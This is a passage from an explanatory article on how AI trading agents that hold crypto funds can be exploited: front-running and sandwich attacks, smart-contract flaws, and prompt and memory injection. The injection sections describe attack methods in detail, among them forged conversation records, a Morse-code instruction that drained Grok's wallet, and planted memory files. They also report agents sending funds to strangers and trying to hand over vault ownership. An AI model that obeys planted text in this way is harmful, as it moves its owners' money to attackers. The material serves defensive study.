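If a strategy is public, outsiders can run it to learn its trades in advance. The simplest way to profit is to make the same trades before the fund does. Suppose TOK trades at $1 and the fund correctly predicts that it will be worth $1.21 tomorrow. The fund can spend $100,000 before the pool reaches that price, and its 90,909 TOK will be worth $110,000, a profit of $10,000. If a copier spends $50,000 first, the fund can only spend another $50,000 before the price reaches $1.21. The copier makes $7,619 and the fund makes $2,381. The copier gets 76% of the profit with half the money because it buys at lower prices. But if the prediction is wrong and TOK stays at $1, the copier loses $2,381.

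A sandwich attack doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right, and Fábrega and colleagues analyse it mathematically. They define the cost of transparency as

*profit of an identical secret fund − profit of the public fund*

In the basic game, the fund first announces a purchase with a price limit. The attacker then chooses how much to buy before the fund's trade and sell after it. If they play only once, the cost of transparency is zero (Theorem 3). The fund sets its limit barely above the current price, so any meaningful purchase by the attacker cancels the fund's trade, leaving the attacker nothing to exploit.

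That result covers only attackers who sell immediately. A copier who wants to hold TOK until tomorrow would be glad if the fund's trade were cancelled. The game also leaves out other traders, whose ordinary purchases would keep cancelling a trade with such a tight limit.

### The threat to cancel every trade

Over many rounds, an attacker can try to extract a share of the fund's profits. The attacker threatens to block every future trade by first pushing the price past the fund's limit, unless the fund loosens that limit enough to make a sandwich attack profitable.

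Fábrega and colleagues analyse a simpler game in place of the market. In each round, the fund offers the attacker an amount *e* from a surplus *s* and keeps *s* − *e*. The attacker either accepts or pays a cost to destroy the whole surplus. By their Theorem 4, the attacker can force the fund to offer some fixed amount *e\** above zero in every round.

The proof compares what the fund earns by paying with what it earns by refusing. Suppose the surplus is $10,000 a round, the attacker demands $3,000, and the fund values each round's profit at 90% of the previous round's. Paying gives it $7,000 a round, worth $70,000 in total:

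*7,000 + 0.9 × 7,000 + 0.9² × 7,000 + … = 7,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9)*

By refusing, the fund earns at most $10,000 once and then nothing. Paying is clearly better, if it believes the threat.

But carrying out the threat costs the attacker money, and after a refusal they would do better to accept even a tiny offer. Fábrega and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker commits to the punishment in advance, for example through a smart contract. Their simplified game leaves out several ways the fund could respond. The fund could make the threat pointless by committing first, through a vault contract with a permanently tight limit. It could also trade in another pool, or keep submitting orders that cost it very little but force the attacker to pay to cancel each one.

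The cost of cancelling a trade comes from Lemma 1. To raise the price from *p* by an amount *m* in a pool with *r* tokens, the attacker must put in

*p × r × (√((p + m) ÷ p) − 1)*

In the TOK pool, raising the price from $1.00 to $1.10 takes $48,809. According to the lemma, the attacker's transaction cost exceeds this amount, but the attacker receives 46,537 TOK in return. If they can sell the tokens back immediately, they lose only fees, about $290 at a rate of 0.3%. If other traders return the price to $1 first, the tokens sell for $44,468, and the loss is about $4,300 plus fees. Just before the lemma, the paper correctly says that the attacker may lose only fees.

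A second mistake is that the simplified game applies the formula with the price limit in place of the price increase, so cancelling a trade appears to cost $414,214 in the TOK pool even when the fund offers nothing. According to Lemma 2, the cost is at most a constant times √*e*, which is zero for an offer of zero. The lemma's proof works only when *e* is at least 1.

Theorem 4 still holds despite both errors, because its proof uses only the fund's payoffs and assumes the attacker's commitment. A lower cost even makes the threat more believable. But the theorem is weak evidence that a public fund would face such demands in practice, because it depends on a commitment that nobody has been seen to make. The risk of copying is the stronger argument against publishing a profitable strategy, since copying requires no threat.

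### Experiments with a fund that sees the future

Fábrega and colleagues also simulated attacks using real market data from two Uniswap pools between 1 June 2024 and 26 July 2025. One pool traded ETH against the dollar-backed token USDC, and the other traded ETH against the memecoin PEPE. The simulated fund traded about twice a day and knew the exact price at its next trade. It bought or sold until the pool reached that price or the fund ran out of money. It sent its trades privately, so attackers had to predict them.

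The team tried 3,072 combinations of strategy, token, starting balance, timing and type of attack. The fund earned less with an attacker present in every combination, although the attacker left individual trades alone when the fees outweighed the possible gain. The following results come from runs in the USDC pool in which the fund started with 300 ETH and the attacker with 200 ETH and 400,000 USDC:

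| What the attacker knew | What the attacker did | Effect on the fund's profit |
|---|---|---|
| The full strategy and schedule | Copied each trade one block earlier | Attacker took nearly as much as the fund would have made alone |
| The full strategy and schedule | Sandwiched each trade | Fell by 27.6% |
| Only "buy" or "sell", ten blocks (about two minutes) ahead | Sandwiched, assuming that each trade would move the price by 1% | Fell by 17.8% |

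The last result is the most worrying for a secret fund. The one-bit signal did nearly two-thirds as much damage as full knowledge, even though it did not reveal the trade's size, its price limit or even whether it would happen. An insider could send such a signal by slightly delaying the software's response, for example, and investors would have little chance of noticing.

Hiding the schedule did not solve the problem either. In another set of runs, the fund traded at random times, twice a day on average, so the attacker knew its strategy but not when it would trade next. The attacker guessed the timing, bought early and held the tokens until the fund had traded. This was still substantially profitable, averaged over 256 runs.

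The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The simulated fund had perfect foresight, which makes the percentages a poor forecast for a real fund. Copying a fund that is always right is bound to be profitable, as is buying before it and waiting. The attacker would do worse against an agent that is often wrong, though so would the investors. The fund also set its price limit at the predicted future price, which leaves far more room for a sandwich than the tight limit in Theorem 3. However, the simulation favored the fund by resetting the market between trades, which removed any harm from the attacker's later sales.

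### Guardrails

A tight price limit is the most direct protection against a sandwich attack, whether the attacker is an insider or an outsider. The limit has to be based on an independent or earlier price, because an attacker can move the pool's price just before the trade. A price limit does little against an insider who buys slowly over several days beforehand.

Fábrega and colleagues propose randomising the agent's trades. The secret strategy would produce a range of acceptable trades with a probability for each, and a separate program, called a randomising wrapper, would pick one. Anyone could inspect the wrapper's code, but it would run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. An insider who knew the strategy would therefore not know which trade was coming.

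How much this helps depends on how different the acceptable trades are. A fund that expects TOK to rise can vary the size of its purchase, but it would be foolish to choose randomly between buying and selling. Revealing the direction alone cost the simulated fund 17.8% of its profit. Random timing suits a long-term strategy better, because an attacker who guesses wrong has to hold the tokens for hours and risk a fall in their price. A dishonest developer could cheat by writing a strategy that gives one trade a probability of 100%, leaving the wrapper nothing to choose from, so the wrapper would have to reject such inputs. Allen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original proposal, say that wrappers still need a theory of their security and tests of how well they work.

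Another proposal is a bounty for anyone who can prove that information is leaking. The claimant predicts some feature of each trade, such as its direction, before it happens. The bounty contract pays if every prediction is correct and the whole series would have been almost impossible to guess. Each prediction contributes

*−log₂(probability of the most likely outcome)*

and the total must reach a threshold such as 128. If buying and selling are equally likely, each correct prediction counts as 1, so the claimant needs 128 in a row. At two trades a day, that takes 64 days. If the fund buys 90% of the time, each counts as only 0.15, and the proof takes more than a year. A leak that is right 60% of the time could be very profitable to exploit but would almost certainly fail this test. An insider would also have little reason to report a leak that earns more than the bounty.

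Fábrega and colleagues also suggest certifying the data used to train a model, to make it harder to build in a hidden signal. This would not stop an employee from reading the agent's decisions as it makes them.

### How conventional finance handles the problem

Conventional investment firms also keep their strategies secret. The ten largest robo-advisers managed more than $350 billion for over 6.7 million clients in 2024. The law lets them keep their algorithms private but restricts what insiders may do with their knowledge. In the United States, for example, investment advisers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interest. Staff who can see clients' trades must regularly report their own trades, and brokers may not trade ahead of a customer's order.

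These rules don't remove the insider's advantage, and people break them, but they deter abuse because regulators can demand a firm's records and find out who owns a brokerage account. The fund can also keep its strategy from competitors while showing it to an auditor or regulator, which avoids much of the conflict between secrecy and oversight.

Fábrega and colleagues point out that many crypto funds fall outside these regimes because no company holds the investors' money. A fund with a known company behind it could still copy some of the rules by requiring staff to register their wallets, banning them from trading the fund's tokens around the time of its trades, and having an outside auditor compare the agent's logs with the blockchain. Part of this is easier on a blockchain because every trade near the fund's own is public. But anyone can create a new address in seconds without giving a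 name, and an insider who used one would leave only a series of suspiciously well-timed trades as evidence.

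## How do outsiders talk an agent into handing over money?

An outsider who can put text in front of the agent may be able to choose its transactions, whereas a sandwich attack exploits a trade the agent has already chosen. The text could be a reply on social media, a web page or a token's name. If the model treats the text as an instruction, the agent may sign a valid transaction that sends money to the attacker.

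### One stream of text

A language model predicts what comes next in a single sequence of text, which contains the owner's instructions, the latest prices, strangers' messages and the agent's record of past trades. It has no strict boundary between commands and data, unlike a well-written payment program, which won't run a customer's name as a command. Developers can label a passage as untrusted, but the label is just more text, and training only gets the model to follow it most of the time. Alqithami notes that attacks still work on many kinds of agent, particularly when web pages and search results appear in the same context as trusted instructions.

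Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, divide what the model reads into four parts:

*context = (user prompts, external data, fixed knowledge, history)*

The model assigns a probability to each possible action based on its context, and the agent takes the most probable one. An attacker adds text to one part of that context to make an action the owner never authorised the most probable.

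| Part of the context | Example | How an attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | "Buy 1 ETH" | Direct injection: writing to the agent as a user |
| External data | Web pages, social media posts, token names | Indirect injection: planting text where the agent will read it |
| Fixed knowledge | The agent's character and rules | Changing the files that define the agent |
| History | Past conversations and trades | Memory injection: planting false records |

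Direct and indirect injection are both forms of prompt injection. An attacker can carry out memory injection by editing the records in the agent's database or, without database access, by sending the agent a message that its software saves. Patlan and colleagues' three attack types do not include changes to an agent's fixed knowledge, but they cite a demonstration in which attackers edited agents' character files to promote fraudulent tokens.

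Freysa, a game on Base in November 2024, was an early public example of direct injection. Its developers instructed an AI agent never to give away the money it held, and players paid for each message they sent to get around that instruction. The first 481 messages failed. The sender of the 482nd won about $47,000 by getting the agent to treat its function for paying out money as one for receiving it.

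### Tests on ElizaOS

Patlan and colleagues tested ElizaOS, a framework for building agents, when bots built with it managed more than $25 million in total. ElizaOS keeps private keys in a plugin, outside the model's context, and the model only triggers the plugin's actions. This stops the model from leaking a key, but an attacker can steal funds without the key if they can get the model to trigger a payment.

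In its first test, the team gave an agent a wallet and told it to post on X and engage with replies. One reply asked for a transfer of 0.001 ETH to an outside address, and the agent sent it. This test ran on Sepolia, a test network. When the team repeated the attack on Ethereum's main network, the agent sent real ETH.

The team then wrapped text from X in markers and told the model to treat everything inside them as data. This stopped the simple attack. But if the owner had recently made a legitimate transfer through another channel, none of the prompt-based defences blocked a malicious request on X. The earlier transfer in the agent's history made the new one look routine.

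An attacker can fabricate an agent's conversation history. ElizaOS stored conversations from all users and platforms in one database and supplied them to its plugins as context. In a test on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network, researchers sent the agent a Discord message containing an invented conversation, formatted like ElizaOS's own records, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question, but the software saved the whole message. When a user on X later asked the agent to send ETH to one address, it sent the ETH to the attacker's address instead. Checking that user's message for hostile text would not have caught the attack, because the request was ordinary.

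The team also directly edited the database of an agent for the Cosmos blockchains. A single false record redirected a valid transfer on a test network. Most outsiders lack the access to do this, but many ElizaOS bots store their memory with online services that an attacker might breach.

### CrAIBench

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench to measure how often such attacks work. It contains 166 simulated tasks, including transfers, trades and votes on a project's decisions, and 685 attack cases. Some attacks change the recipient or token in the user's request, while others add an unrelated action.

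They tested four models on the 135 tasks that take several steps, using 564 attack cases. The same hostile instructions appeared either in external data or in the agent's retrieved memory. The agents ran with three different prompts, all of which marked retrieved text as data. The basic prompt had no further protection, the cautious prompt warned about hostile instructions, and the confirmation prompt told the agent to ask the user before any transaction. Pooling the case counts gives these success rates for the attackers:

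| Model | Attack through | Basic prompt | Cautious prompt | Confirmation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | External data | 59% | 58% | 18% |
| | Memory | 93% | 92% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | External data | 74% | 29% | 5% |
| | Memory | 95% | 77% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | External data | 75% | 13% | 13% |
| | Memory | 78% | 64% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | External data | 2% | 1% | 1% |
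| | Memory | 75% | 51% | 40% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the four, almost always resisted hostile text in external data but followed it in three-quarters of cases when it appeared in memory. The confirmation prompt helped most, but it made agents much less useful. GPT-4o completed 90% of ordinary tasks with the basic prompt and only 19% with the confirmation prompt, presumably because nobody in the simulation answered its questions.

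The memory figures understate how hard the attack is, because each case began with the hostile text already stored and retrieved.

Training the model worked better than warning it. Patlan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 2,199 blockchain requests with hostile memories added, along with 3,000 ordinary tasks. The success rate of memory attacks across 121 cases fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. The model completed the user's own task in 85.1% of the attacked cases, up from 44.6%. But the test covered only single-step tasks and a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't show how well the training would work against an attacker who keeps changing the text.

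### Hostile text and newer models

All four models in the CrAIBench table are old, and newer ones are harder to fool with a single message. Ghosh had Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku operate a wallet on a test blockchain. Each attempted ten tasks, six of which contained hostile text. Both ignored a fake invoice and a fake liquidity pool. Opus fell for one of the six attacks, depositing funds into a fake bridge described in the documentation. Haiku made the same mistake and, by its own account, also tried to follow instructions to claim a fraudulent giveaway and to hand over ownership of a vault. A safety filter blocked both attempts.

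Twelve attacks are too few for a reliable success rate, and the models knew they were on a test blockchain, which may have made them more or less careful. The fake bridge is still a useful example because depositing money in a bridge is normal and nothing in the request looked wrong. To avoid the theft, the agent had to know that the contract belonged to a thief.

Attackers can also try more than once. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's November 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4.5, in which attacks on coding agents succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some situations were evidently much harder to exploit than others. Still, a low success rate per message does little to protect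 an agent that reads thousands of public posts.

Vague instructions, such as telling a trading agent to "find good opportunities", add to the risk. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of adaptive attacks, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on banking tasks without defences. Attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the user left the choice of action to the agent, compared with 13.9% when the user specified everything.

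### Does planted text last?

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, planted hostile instructions in the files that coding agents use as long-term memory, then gave the agents ordinary tasks. They ran each combination ten times:

| Planted instruction | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add code that prints a private login key | 80% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
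| Install outdated software with known security flaws | 100% | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Recommend a particular credit card | 10% | 0% | 40% | 100% |

The two stronger models never exposed the key, but GPT-5.5 recommended the card every time. GPT-5.2 scored 0% for the software because it failed to run the installation, not because it treated the software as suspicious. The instruction to recommend a card looks like an ordinary preference, and a planted note saying that the owner favours a certain token would too. An agent that refuses to send money to a stranger might therefore still buy the stranger's token.

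An agent that recognises hostile text may still leave it in memory. Opus 4.7 often identified the credit card instruction as an attack, ignored it and asked the user whether to delete it. When Gadgil and colleagues planted two different attacks, both were still in the model's memory at the end of 93% of runs. If the owner later switches to a cheaper model, that model reads the same files and may obey them. Haiku's rate of exposing the key rose from 60% to 100% in a second session because the first had left similar code in the project. DX Terminal Pro's agents made a related mistake when they treated their own past sales as precedents.

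Gadgil and colleagues found in early trials that outside text could not easily make these agents rewrite their memory files. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems that save a record of each session automatically, as ElizaOS does. But when hostile text was added once to something the agent read in its first session, four of the five systems stored at least part of it in over 97% of runs.

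Stored text does harm only if the system retrieves it later and the agent acts on it:

*share of later tasks affected = share in which the text is retrieved × share of those in which the agent obeys*

With GPT-5.6 Luna, a memory system called A-MEM retrieved the hostile text in 90% of later tasks, and the attack succeeded in 23% of those, or 21% of all later tasks. A system called Graphiti retrieved the text in only 33% of tasks, which lowered the overall success rate to 8%. After another AI model refined the text for each memory system, the range of success rates across the five systems rose from 8–21% to 9–46%.

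The attack works less often when the agent has a long history. In another experiment, the agents had about 50 ordinary conversations in memory before they read the refined text, and it affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. But small chances add up over many tasks, and with the memory system Memora, the attacker succeeded at least once in 45% of runs. A fund's agent may run hundreds of times a day, which gives the attack many chances to succeed, although the effect tended to fade with time in most of the systems.

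### How Grok's wallet lost 3 billion tokens

On 4 May 2026, an attacker took tokens worth at least $150,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The wallet came from Bankr, a service that lets people manage cryptocurrency by posting on X. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr as saying that every X account that interacts with the service automatically gets a wallet, and that whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok's public posts could therefore act as payment orders, although nobody at xAI managed the wallet.

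This arrangement had caused trouble for Bankr before. In March 2025, an X user got Grok to propose a name for a new token, DebtReliefBot (DRB). After 17 tokens had appeared this way, the developers stopped Bankr from responding to Grok, according to ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*. They later rewrote the software and left that block out.

The theft took four steps:

1. The attacker sent Grok's wallet a Bankr Club Membership token, which unlocked the wallet's full transfer functions.
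2. The attacker posted a message on X in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it.
3. Grok's public reply contained the decoded text, an instruction to Bankr's bot to send tokens to the attacker.
4. Bankr's bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB on Base.

The blockchain records the transfer, but some details of the earlier steps are less certain. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* says that the attacker found the membership token already in the wallet, while BeInCrypto and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* say that the attacker sent it. The original message has disappeared from X, so accounts of it rely on other people's posts.

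Estimates of the tokens' value range from about $150,000 to $200,000, a range also given in the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*. The recipient quickly sold them. Bankr said about 80% of the money came back and the rest remained in dispute. A group representing DRB holders said the attacker offered to return funds only after they had identified him.

Grok did an ordinary translation, and Bankr carried out a command from an account that controlled the wallet. The flaw was in the connection between them, because Bankr checked which account had posted the command but not whether the account's owner wanted the payment. The membership token made this worse, since an outsider could apparently expand the wallet's powers by sending it the token.

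Bankr has since restored a stricter block on Grok. It also offers owners optional controls, including a switch that disables commands from X replies and a list of internet addresses allowed to use an account's access key. The switch would have stopped this theft, but the address list would not, because the command came through X. Somebody also has to turn these controls on, and this wallet had no administrator.

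### Can software filter out hostile text?

Marking untrusted text takes little effort and is worth doing. It stopped the simplest attack on ElizaOS, but it does little against false records that look like the agent's own. It also wouldn't have helped Bankr, which treated Grok's reply as a trusted command.

A detection filter scans text before the agent reads it. In *AutoDojo*, a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro from under 10% to zero. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. With the filter in place, adaptive attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks had without it.

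Another option is to have a second model review each transaction. In Ghosh's test, Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer prevented 35 of 60 harmful scenarios (58.3%). It caught some risks that ordinary checks missed, such as a large swap with no minimum output. But it allowed two of five payments that sent an invoice's money to the attacker, and all five deposits into a fake bridge. Showing it a simulation of each transaction did not improve the overall result. In one type of attack, a liquidity pool worked normally during the simulation and changed afterwards. The reviewer approved two of these five attacks without the simulation and all five with it.

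Memory needs its own protection. Patlan and colleagues call for strict isolation and integrity checks, so that only verified records influence a payment. A separate history for each user, for example, would have stopped the Discord message from affecting the X user's transfer. Allen and colleagues suggest running the agent in a trusted execution environment, so that the server's owner can't alter its memory. The owner might still erase recent records by restoring an older copy, although researchers have developed ways to prevent this. The environment also can't detect whether a message is hostile when the agent saves it.

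### Separating reading from spending

A stronger approach keeps hostile text away from the part of the system that can spend money. One model reads the news and social media but has no access to the wallet. It can pass on only a few fixed values, such as a score from 1 to 10 for each permitted token. A second model or a conventional program uses the scores to decide on trades and never sees the original text. Planted text can still cause a misleading score and a bad trade, but it can't add a new recipient.

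Separating the system that reads messages from the one that spends money isn't enough if the first passes free text to the second. Grok read the message and Bankr could spend the money, but the command still got through because Bankr accepted Grok's sentence as written. Alqithami recommends converting each intended action into a standard form before authorising it, and blocking risky actions unless an independent check or the user approves them.

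Separation reduces flexibility. For example, a score from 1 to 10 can't convey that a token's developers have just announced a complicated change to its payout rules. DX Terminal Pro largely avoided the problem because its prompts gave outsiders few places to plant text.

### Fixed recipients and confirmation elsewhere

A fixed list of allowed recipients (an allowlist), enforced outside the model, works even when the model is completely fooled. It would have stopped the ElizaOS transfers and the payment from Grok's wallet, unless the attacker's address was already on the list. In Ghosh's tests, an allowlist stopped all ten payments of one kind, which went directly to the attacker, and all ten of another, which used a look-alike address.

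Patlan and colleagues warn that a list of approved addresses is inconvenient for people who often pay new ones, and that attackers may alter the list or persuade the owner to add an entry. A fund needs less flexibility than a personal assistant. Its agent can trade without paying outsiders, so the contract can require every trade to return its proceeds to the vault. The list won't prevent a bad trade with an accomplice, so the contract also needs a limit on losses.

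Confirmation through another channel, such as a phone notification, lets the user approve payments that a fixed list would block. If the software that executes payments sends the notification, the model can't skip it. CrAIBench's confirmation prompt instead relied on the model to request confirmation, and in one of the benchmark's attacks the agent was told that the user had already approved the action. The notification should take the recipient and amount from the transaction, since a deceived model may write a misleading summary.

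Patlan and colleagues regard manual confirmation as a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation. Manual confirmation, like a delay, suits rare actions better than everyday swaps.

### When detection fails

Better detection makes attacks succeed less often but doesn't reduce the loss when one succeeds. Suppose one hostile message in 1,000 succeeds against an agent that can send $174,000, roughly what Grok's wallet lost by one estimate. Each message is then worth $174 to the attacker on average, and posting one costs almost nothing. If the contract limits transfers to $500 a day, the average gain falls to 50 cents per message, or less if several succeed on the same day.

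The daily spending limit also caps losses from new attacks that filters don't recognize, because it applies to the transaction, not the text that prompted it. But if a hostile instruction stays in the agent's memory, the agent can spend the full allowance again every day, so the owner has to pause the agent and also find and delete the planted text.

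## What if the contracts or price feeds the agent relies on are flawed?

An agent can ignore every hostile message and still lose money, because a contract it uses may contain a mistake or receive a false price. The vault's limits give only partial protection because they control which contracts the agent calls and how much it sends, but not what those contracts do with the money.

### Faulty code, old permissions and hostile tokens

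A contract runs exactly as its developers wrote it, mistakes included. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, collected 541 real attacks from 2020 to 2026 and sorted them by the mistake that made each one possible:

| Root cause | Share of attacks | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting error | 32% | The contract miscalculates who owns what |
| Price manipulation | 23% | The contract relies on a price that an attacker can move |
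| Access control | 18% | Outsiders can use a function meant for the owner |
| Input validation | 17% | The contract accepts a value it should reject |
| Reentrancy | 9% | An attacker calls the contract again before it has updated its records |

In March 2023, an attacker made $8.6 million by exploiting a flaw in the SafeMoon token's contract. The function for destroying tokens did not check whether the caller owned them. If someone destroys most of the tokens in a liquidity pool, the pool's pricing formula raises the price of the rest, and anyone who already holds some can sell them for far more than before.

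A second weakness comes from approvals. Before an exchange can take a token from a vault, the vault has to approve the exchange, and the token's contract records the approval and a maximum amount. Many applications ask for an unlimited approval so that users don't have to grant a new one for every trade. The approval stays valid after the trade, and even after the application has closed. White's *Magic Eden users lose NFTs and $1.8 million in wETH* reports that in September 2026, thieves exploited old approvals for a payment contract that the marketplace Magic Eden had stopped using in late 2024. They took about $1.78 million in a form of ETH and hundreds of digital collectibles. An agent can avoid this by approving only the amount it is about to spend, which costs slightly more in transaction fees.

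Tokens can be dangerous too, since each one is a contract written by its issuer. A common fraud is a token that anyone can buy but only the issuer can sell. If an agent buys $1,000 worth, the price will climb because others are buying and cannot sell. The agent will then report a profit it can never collect. Software can simulate a purchase and a sale before the agent commits any money, but if the issuer can block sales later, a successful simulation shows only that the token can be sold now.

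Some contracts also change after the fund has approved them. Users call a fixed address, which forwards each call to code stored elsewhere, and an administrator can replace that code. According to the security company Halborn, a thief exploited this design in April 2026 to take about $5 million from Wasabi Protocol, a trading platform. The thief had the key to the only administrator account and used it to install malicious code in several contracts. The addresses stayed the same, so an allowlist would still have let an agent deposit money there. Wasabi's software supported a waiting period for such changes, but the developers had set it to zero. A fund can protect itself by storing a fingerprint of the code it reviewed, including the code behind the forwarding address, and refusing to send money if the fingerprint changes.

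### A false price for a single transaction

A contract can't look up a price by itself. It has to read one from a price feed or from a liquidity pool, and a large trade can move a small pool's price. Suppose a lending contract accepts TOK as collateral, values it at the current price in the earlier pool of $1,000,000 and 1,000,000 TOK, and lends up to 75% of that value. Ignoring fees, an attacker can do the following in one transaction:

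1. Take a flash loan of $1,000,000. The lender needs no collateral, because the network cancels the whole transaction if the borrower doesn't repay by the end of it.
2. Spend the loan on 500,000 TOK, which pushes the pool's price from $1 to $4.
3. Deposit the TOK as collateral. The lending contract values it at $2,000,000 and lends $1,500,000.
4. Repay the flash loan, abandon the collateral and keep $500,000.

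Once other traders have brought the price back to $1, the abandoned TOK sells for $333,333. The people whose dollars the contract lent out lose about $1.17 million in total. An agent that had deposited dollars there would share the loss, even if its owner had forbidden it to touch TOK.

One defence is to use an average price. Ethereum adds about 300 blocks an hour, so if TOK costs $4 for one block and $1 for the rest, the hourly average is $1.01. To move the average much, the attacker has to keep the price high for many blocks while other traders sell into the inflated pool, and a flash loan can't be used for that.

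However, averages lag behind real price changes. Half an hour after TOK falls from $1 to $0.50, its hourly average is still $0.75. The contract would then lend $0.56 against a token worth $0.50, and borrowers could profit by taking the loan and never repaying it.

A price feed such as Chainlink combines prices from several markets, so moving the price in one pool has little effect. This doesn't help with a memecoin that trades in only one pool. Relying on a feed also makes the fund dependent on whoever runs it, and if the feed stops updating, contracts may keep using an old price.

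Flash-loan attacks were a leading technique in 2020. They now cause a fraction of a percent of losses, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026*, which summarises a report by the security company Immunefi.

### Stolen keys and systems that sign anything

Even if the code is perfect, someone with an administrator's key can do as much damage as a coding error. According to Berkheiser (2026) in *Hack Track*, an attacker obtained such a key on 18 May 2026 to Echo Protocol, which issues a bitcoin-linked token called eBTC. The attacker created 1,000 unbacked eBTC, deposited 45 of them in the lending protocol Curvance and borrowed about $867,000 worth of another, fully usable bitcoin token.

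Extra keys improve security only if several people have to sign. The issuer StablR had three keys to the contract that creates its tokens, but any one of them was enough to control it, so thieves had three targets instead of one. In May 2026 an attacker obtained one key, locked out the other two and made about $2.8 million.

In the largest theft on record, on 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance without stealing a key. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, explains that Binance's own systems signed every transaction the attackers wrote, and that most of the money left in about twenty minutes. Exchanges keep some of their money in wallets that pay withdrawals without a person approving each one. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), Binance said the attackers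 had reached its wallet engineers' devices using a tampered developer download, a fake recruitment process and the company's internal AI tools. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials.

An agent's operator key works under conditions similar to those at Binance, since software must be able to use it at any hour without human approval. Storing the key in a separate signing service protects it from theft, but doesn't protect the vault if an attacker can submit transactions for signing that look like the agent's own. The limits in the vault contract therefore still matter.

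### Why a sound vault isn't enough

Even if a vault's own code has no flaws, its money depends on every contract where the agent puts it, every token it holds and every price feed those contracts use. Suppose each outside contract has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent. For *n* contracts,

*chance of at least one failure = 1 − 0.98ⁿ*

If each contract has an independent 2% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is 18% for ten contracts and 64% for fifty. If the agent divides the money equally among ten contracts, each failure loses only a tenth of it, so the average yearly loss is still 2%. Unlimited approvals remove this protection. If the vault keeps most of its money in one token and all ten contracts have unlimited approval to transfer that token, a failure in any one of them can lose nearly everything, and the chance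 of a near-total loss is 18%.

Contracts rely on each other, so a failure in one can spread to others. Curvance depositors depended on the security of Echo's key even if they had never used Echo. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s Crypto Ambitions Dealt a Setback by Latest Hack* (2026) describes a much larger case in April, when the theft of nearly $300 million from a small project set off a $10 billion run on the largest decentralised lending platform.

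Add-ons to the vault are another source of risk. In its review of the main hacks of May 2026, Halborn describes SquidRouterModule, a third-party add-on for a type of wallet contract. The add-on accepted any message that contained a fixed string, which anyone could read in its published code. An attacker used the string to take about $3.2 million from 86 wallets. Developers can use the same kind of add-on to give an agent restricted permissions, so these add-ons need as careful a review as the vault.

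An agent that searches for the highest yield can add contracts quickly, and the newest ones have had the least testing.

### The share-inflation attack

A new vault can lose a depositor's money even when it correctly applies the usual share formula. Contracts calculate in whole numbers, so a vault measures tokens in tiny units, often 10¹⁸ to a token. When the formula gives a fraction of a unit, the vault rounds down.

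The attack works on an empty vault:

1. The attacker deposits one unit of a token and receives one unit of shares, the smallest possible amount.
2. The attacker sends 10,000 tokens straight to the vault's address without using the deposit function. The vault creates no shares for this gift, so its single unit of shares is now worth just over 10,000 tokens.
3. An agent deposits 10,000 tokens. The formula (deposit × existing shares ÷ existing assets) gives 10,000 × 1 ÷ (slightly more than 10,000), which is just under one and rounds down to zero. The vault keeps the tokens and gives the agent nothing.
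4. The attacker redeems the only unit of shares for all 20,000 tokens and makes a profit of 10,000.

Larger deposits lose less because the vault rounds away a smaller part of them:

| Agent's deposit (tokens) | Units of shares received | Attacker's gain (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 15,000 | 1 | 2,500 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 1,667 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 |

The attacker has to own nearly all the shares, since otherwise most of the gift goes to the other owners, so new vaults are the usual target. On a network with a public queue, the attacker can wait for a large first deposit to appear in the queue and pay to go ahead of it.

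The simplest defence is for the depositor to set a minimum number of shares to accept, like the minimum output on a trade. The deposit in step 3 would then fail and the agent would keep its tokens. The basic deposit function in ERC-4626, the common vault standard, has no such setting, so the agent's software or an intermediate contract has to add the check.

The vault's developers can also make the first deposit themselves and lock the shares forever. If they deposit one token and receive 10¹⁸ units of shares, nearly all of the attacker's 10,000-token gift goes to the locked shares, so the attacker can't get it back. This costs the developers one token, and they have to do it before anyone else can deposit.

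Alternatively, the vault can keep its own record of deposits and ignore tokens that arrive any other way, so the gift doesn't affect the value of a share. But the vault will also ignore legitimate income that arrives as a direct transfer, unless the developers write code to record it.

Many vaults instead pretend that some extra shares already exist. With 1,000 of these virtual shares and one virtual unit of assets, the formula becomes

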